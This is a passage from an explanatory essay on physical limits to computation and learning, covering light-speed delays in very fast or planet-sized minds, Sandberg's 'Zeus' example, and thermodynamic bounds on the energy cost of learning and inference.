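Here E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant. The limit is about 6 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. Hans Bremermann's older limit, mc²/h, assumes that a computer uses the energy equivalent of its entire mass m, which gives 1.4 × 10^50 steps per second for one kilogram. At 10^16 operations per second, the brain is about 10^34 times slower than the limit for its mass. A one-kilogram AI chip that does 10^15 operations per second is about 10^35 times slower than the limit for its mass.

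Chemistry sets a much lower limit. According to Sandberg, parts made of ordinary molecules would start to break up if they switched more than about 10^15 times a second, because each switch would involve more energy than a chemical bond can withstand. That is still 500,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor and five trillion times as fast as a neuron. Heat would limit most designs to lower speeds. Sandberg calculates that a cubic centimetre holding 10^12 bits and switching 10^15 times a second would give off 2.8 million watts even at Landauer's minimum, enough to vaporise it.

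### Why delay matters most

No signal can travel faster than light, which is 2.5 million times faster than even the fastest nerve signals. Light in an optical fibre already travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, so better engineering can do little to shorten the delay between distant computers.

A signal takes at least 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. A person wouldn't notice this delay, but a mind running a million times faster would experience it as 56 minutes. If it needed ten facts from a data store that far away, and each answer determined the next question, the ten round trips would take 18.5 hours of its own time.

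Sandberg measures the effect with a simple ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

For a human brain, S is 0.1 metres divided by (100 metres per second × 0.001 seconds), or about 1, so a signal can cross the brain in roughly the time a neuron takes for one step. If S is much larger, each part takes many steps before signals from the others reach it.

The human mind takes at least a tenth of a second to act as a whole, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time. Sandberg therefore estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could be about that wide before delays began to slow it down. The other rows of the table scale his figure.

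| Speed compared with a person | Largest size without slowing down | Time for a signal to cross 1,000 km, as the mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | 0.0033 seconds |
| 1,000 | 30 km | 3.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 30 m | 56 minutes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 cm | 39 days |

A mind can therefore think as a single unit if it is large and slow or small and fast, but a mind that is both large and fast has to divide into parts that work mostly on their own. Chips that train a network together already have a mild version of this problem.

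Sandberg's example of a very large mind is "Zeus", a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing nodes are each a third of a millimetre across and switch about a trillion times a second. In the time a signal takes to travel between distant nodes, each node can switch around 40 billion times. Connections fill almost the whole interior, and the nodes form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface.

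Zeus would also have to compute almost entirely in reversible steps. At its working temperature of 4 kelvins, it can radiate away the heat from at most 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second. Its dimensions leave room for about 5 × 10^28 nodes, although Sandberg's own count is a billion times higher. Even with the smaller number, at most about one step in 200 million could erase a bit.

Sandberg thinks a hierarchy could preserve some unity. People react quickly because fast, specialised parts of the brain handle most perception and movement, while slower processes oversee them. People also experience their minds as unified despite internal delays of several hundred milliseconds. A planet-sized mind might work the same way with more levels, but its highest level would still be slow. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a planet-sized system whose parts all stayed in step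 could run at only about 25 cycles a second.

Delay is less of a problem for knowledge that a mind can copy. One cubic centimetre of molecular memory could hold about 80 million copies of the information in Llama 3's training text. Every part of a large mind could therefore keep its own copy of everything people have written. The parts would have to wait only for new discoveries and for answers that depend on one another.

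### The heat of learning

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, derived a limit for learning similar to Landauer's limit for erasing information. They modelled a single neuron that receives signals from many others and has to learn whether to fire for each pattern of activity among them. The correct answers are random, so the neuron can't use a general rule.

The neuron stores what it learns in its weights, which jitter because of heat. A learning rule pushes each weight in a direction that depends on the patterns and their correct answers. Goldt and Seifert measured learning by how much the neuron's response reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. By this measure, a neuron that is right half the time has learned nothing, and one that is right 90 percent of the time has learned about 0.53 bits per pattern.

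In everyday units, their result is:

information learned ≤ (ΔS + Q/T) / (k ln 2)

The information is the total over all the patterns, in bits. ΔS is the total change in the weights' entropy, or disorder, and Q is the heat they give off.

Suppose a neuron has one weight and learns one pattern. The learning rule pushes the weight up if the neuron should fire and down if it shouldn't. To someone who doesn't know the correct answer, the weight could now be in either of two places instead of one, so its entropy has risen by up to one bit. This increase is unavoidable. The push also produces heat, and a sudden push produces the most. Spreading the push over ten times the weight's natural settling time cuts the heat by 82 percent, and over a hundred times, by 98 percent. A single weight can approach perfect efficiency if the push is strong and slow enough. With many patterns, the simple learning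 rule that was tested never did, partly because it doesn't use all the information in the examples.

Takahashi and Hayashi restate the inequality for learners in general. If a learner keeps reusing its memory, so that ΔS averages to zero, it must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat for every bit it learns. At room temperature, it could learn at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

They compare this with two language models trained on the same text. Training the larger one took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, and its better predictions would save about 450 million bits in compressing a billion tokens, or about 0.1 bits per extra joule. This figure depends on the length of the test, since two billion tokens would double it. An estimate based instead on the most the weights could hold, 3.6 bits per parameter, gives about half a bit per joule for the larger model.

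People do no better on this measure. A 20-watt brain uses about 50 billion joules in 80 years and retains around a billion bits, or 0.02 bits per joule, although it also uses that energy for seeing, moving and staying alive. Landauer's minimum for storing a billion bits in reused memory is about 3 × 10^−12 joules. Learning may account for only a small part of the brain's energy use. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that the chemical changes behind learning use 4 to 11 percent as much energy as sending signals across synapses.

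### Energy per unit of intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, extends the idea from information to intelligence, measured as a weighted score on a set of tasks. The minimum power per unit of intelligence is:

P / I ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (ατ)

P is power, I is intelligence and τ is the time the work takes. F is the hardware's overhead, the ratio of the energy it uses to Landauer's minimum. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most α times the number of irreversible operations, so α is the most intelligence one such operation can yield. He justifies this by arguing that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memories, which can't be undone. But nobody has measured α, better algorithms could raise it, and the assumption might fail for a machine that planned mostly in reversible steps. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies.

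Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, analyzes networks that physically settle into their answers, as a set of connected springs would. Getting an answer requires no minimum energy if the input changes slowly enough, but setting the weights requires at least a few kT each. If training a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 10^−20 joules per weight for every token, the total is 150,000 joules, about what a kettle uses in 75 seconds. By Takahashi and Hayashi's figure for chips, a training run of that size would take about 100 million kilowatt-hours.

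These limits depend heavily on the assumptions made. *Thermodynamics of classifiers* (2026) finds that a device that sorts inputs into two classes can do no better than guess if it produces no entropy. This need not contradict Tkachenko's result of zero energy use, which applies only to infinitely slow operation. In Tkachenko's simulations, accuracy also collapsed when a network running at finite speed gave off too little energy.

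In *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum energy a computer needs to fit a straight line to data. This energy depends mainly on the number of data points, because they assume that the computer erases each point after using it. They note that reversible methods exist, and a computer that kept its data could delay this energy use.

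### How remote are the bounds?

Steady growth would close even these enormous gaps sooner than one might expect. The last column shows how long technology would take to reach each bound if it kept improving by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware.

| Bound | Brain's distance from it | Distance for current technology | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
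| Energy to erase a bit | 10^7 to 10^8 times | 10^9 times (AI chip) | About 50 |
| Information in a region | 5 × 10^27 times | 8 × 10^24 times (memory card) | About 140 |
| Steps per second | 10^34 times | 10^35 times (AI chip) | About 200 |
| Signal speed | 2.5 million times | 1.5 times (optical fibre) | About 1 |

These bounds mean that no mind with finite matter and energy can learn without limit, but they give little support to the claim that its limits would resemble ours. None of them explains why people learn at around 10 bits per second, since overwriting memory at that rate would take only 3 × 10^−20 watts at Landauer's minimum. A machine's growth would probably also slow before it reached the first three bounds. Genewein and colleagues point out that practical obstacles usually slow growth in finite systems long before it reaches an ultimate limit.

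A learner's data can limit how fast it learns well before physics does. Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, derived a maximum rate at which a network's weights can take in information about the source of its data. When they trained a simple model to find the slope of a line, the rate at which it took in information rose until it almost reached this maximum. In their example, the maximum is proportional to the number of examples per step and inversely proportional to the noise in the data, and a more energy-efficient chip wouldn't raise it.

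The speed of light is the physical limit most likely to produce something like a human one. If a very fast mind were spread over 1,000 kilometres, its parts would each do an hour's worth of thinking before a message arrived. They would work much like researchers in different cities, except that they could send one another whole libraries at a time. Sandberg's calculations left out limits on learning, the difficulty of problems and the reliability of software, but he thought these might prove harder to overcome than the physical limits.
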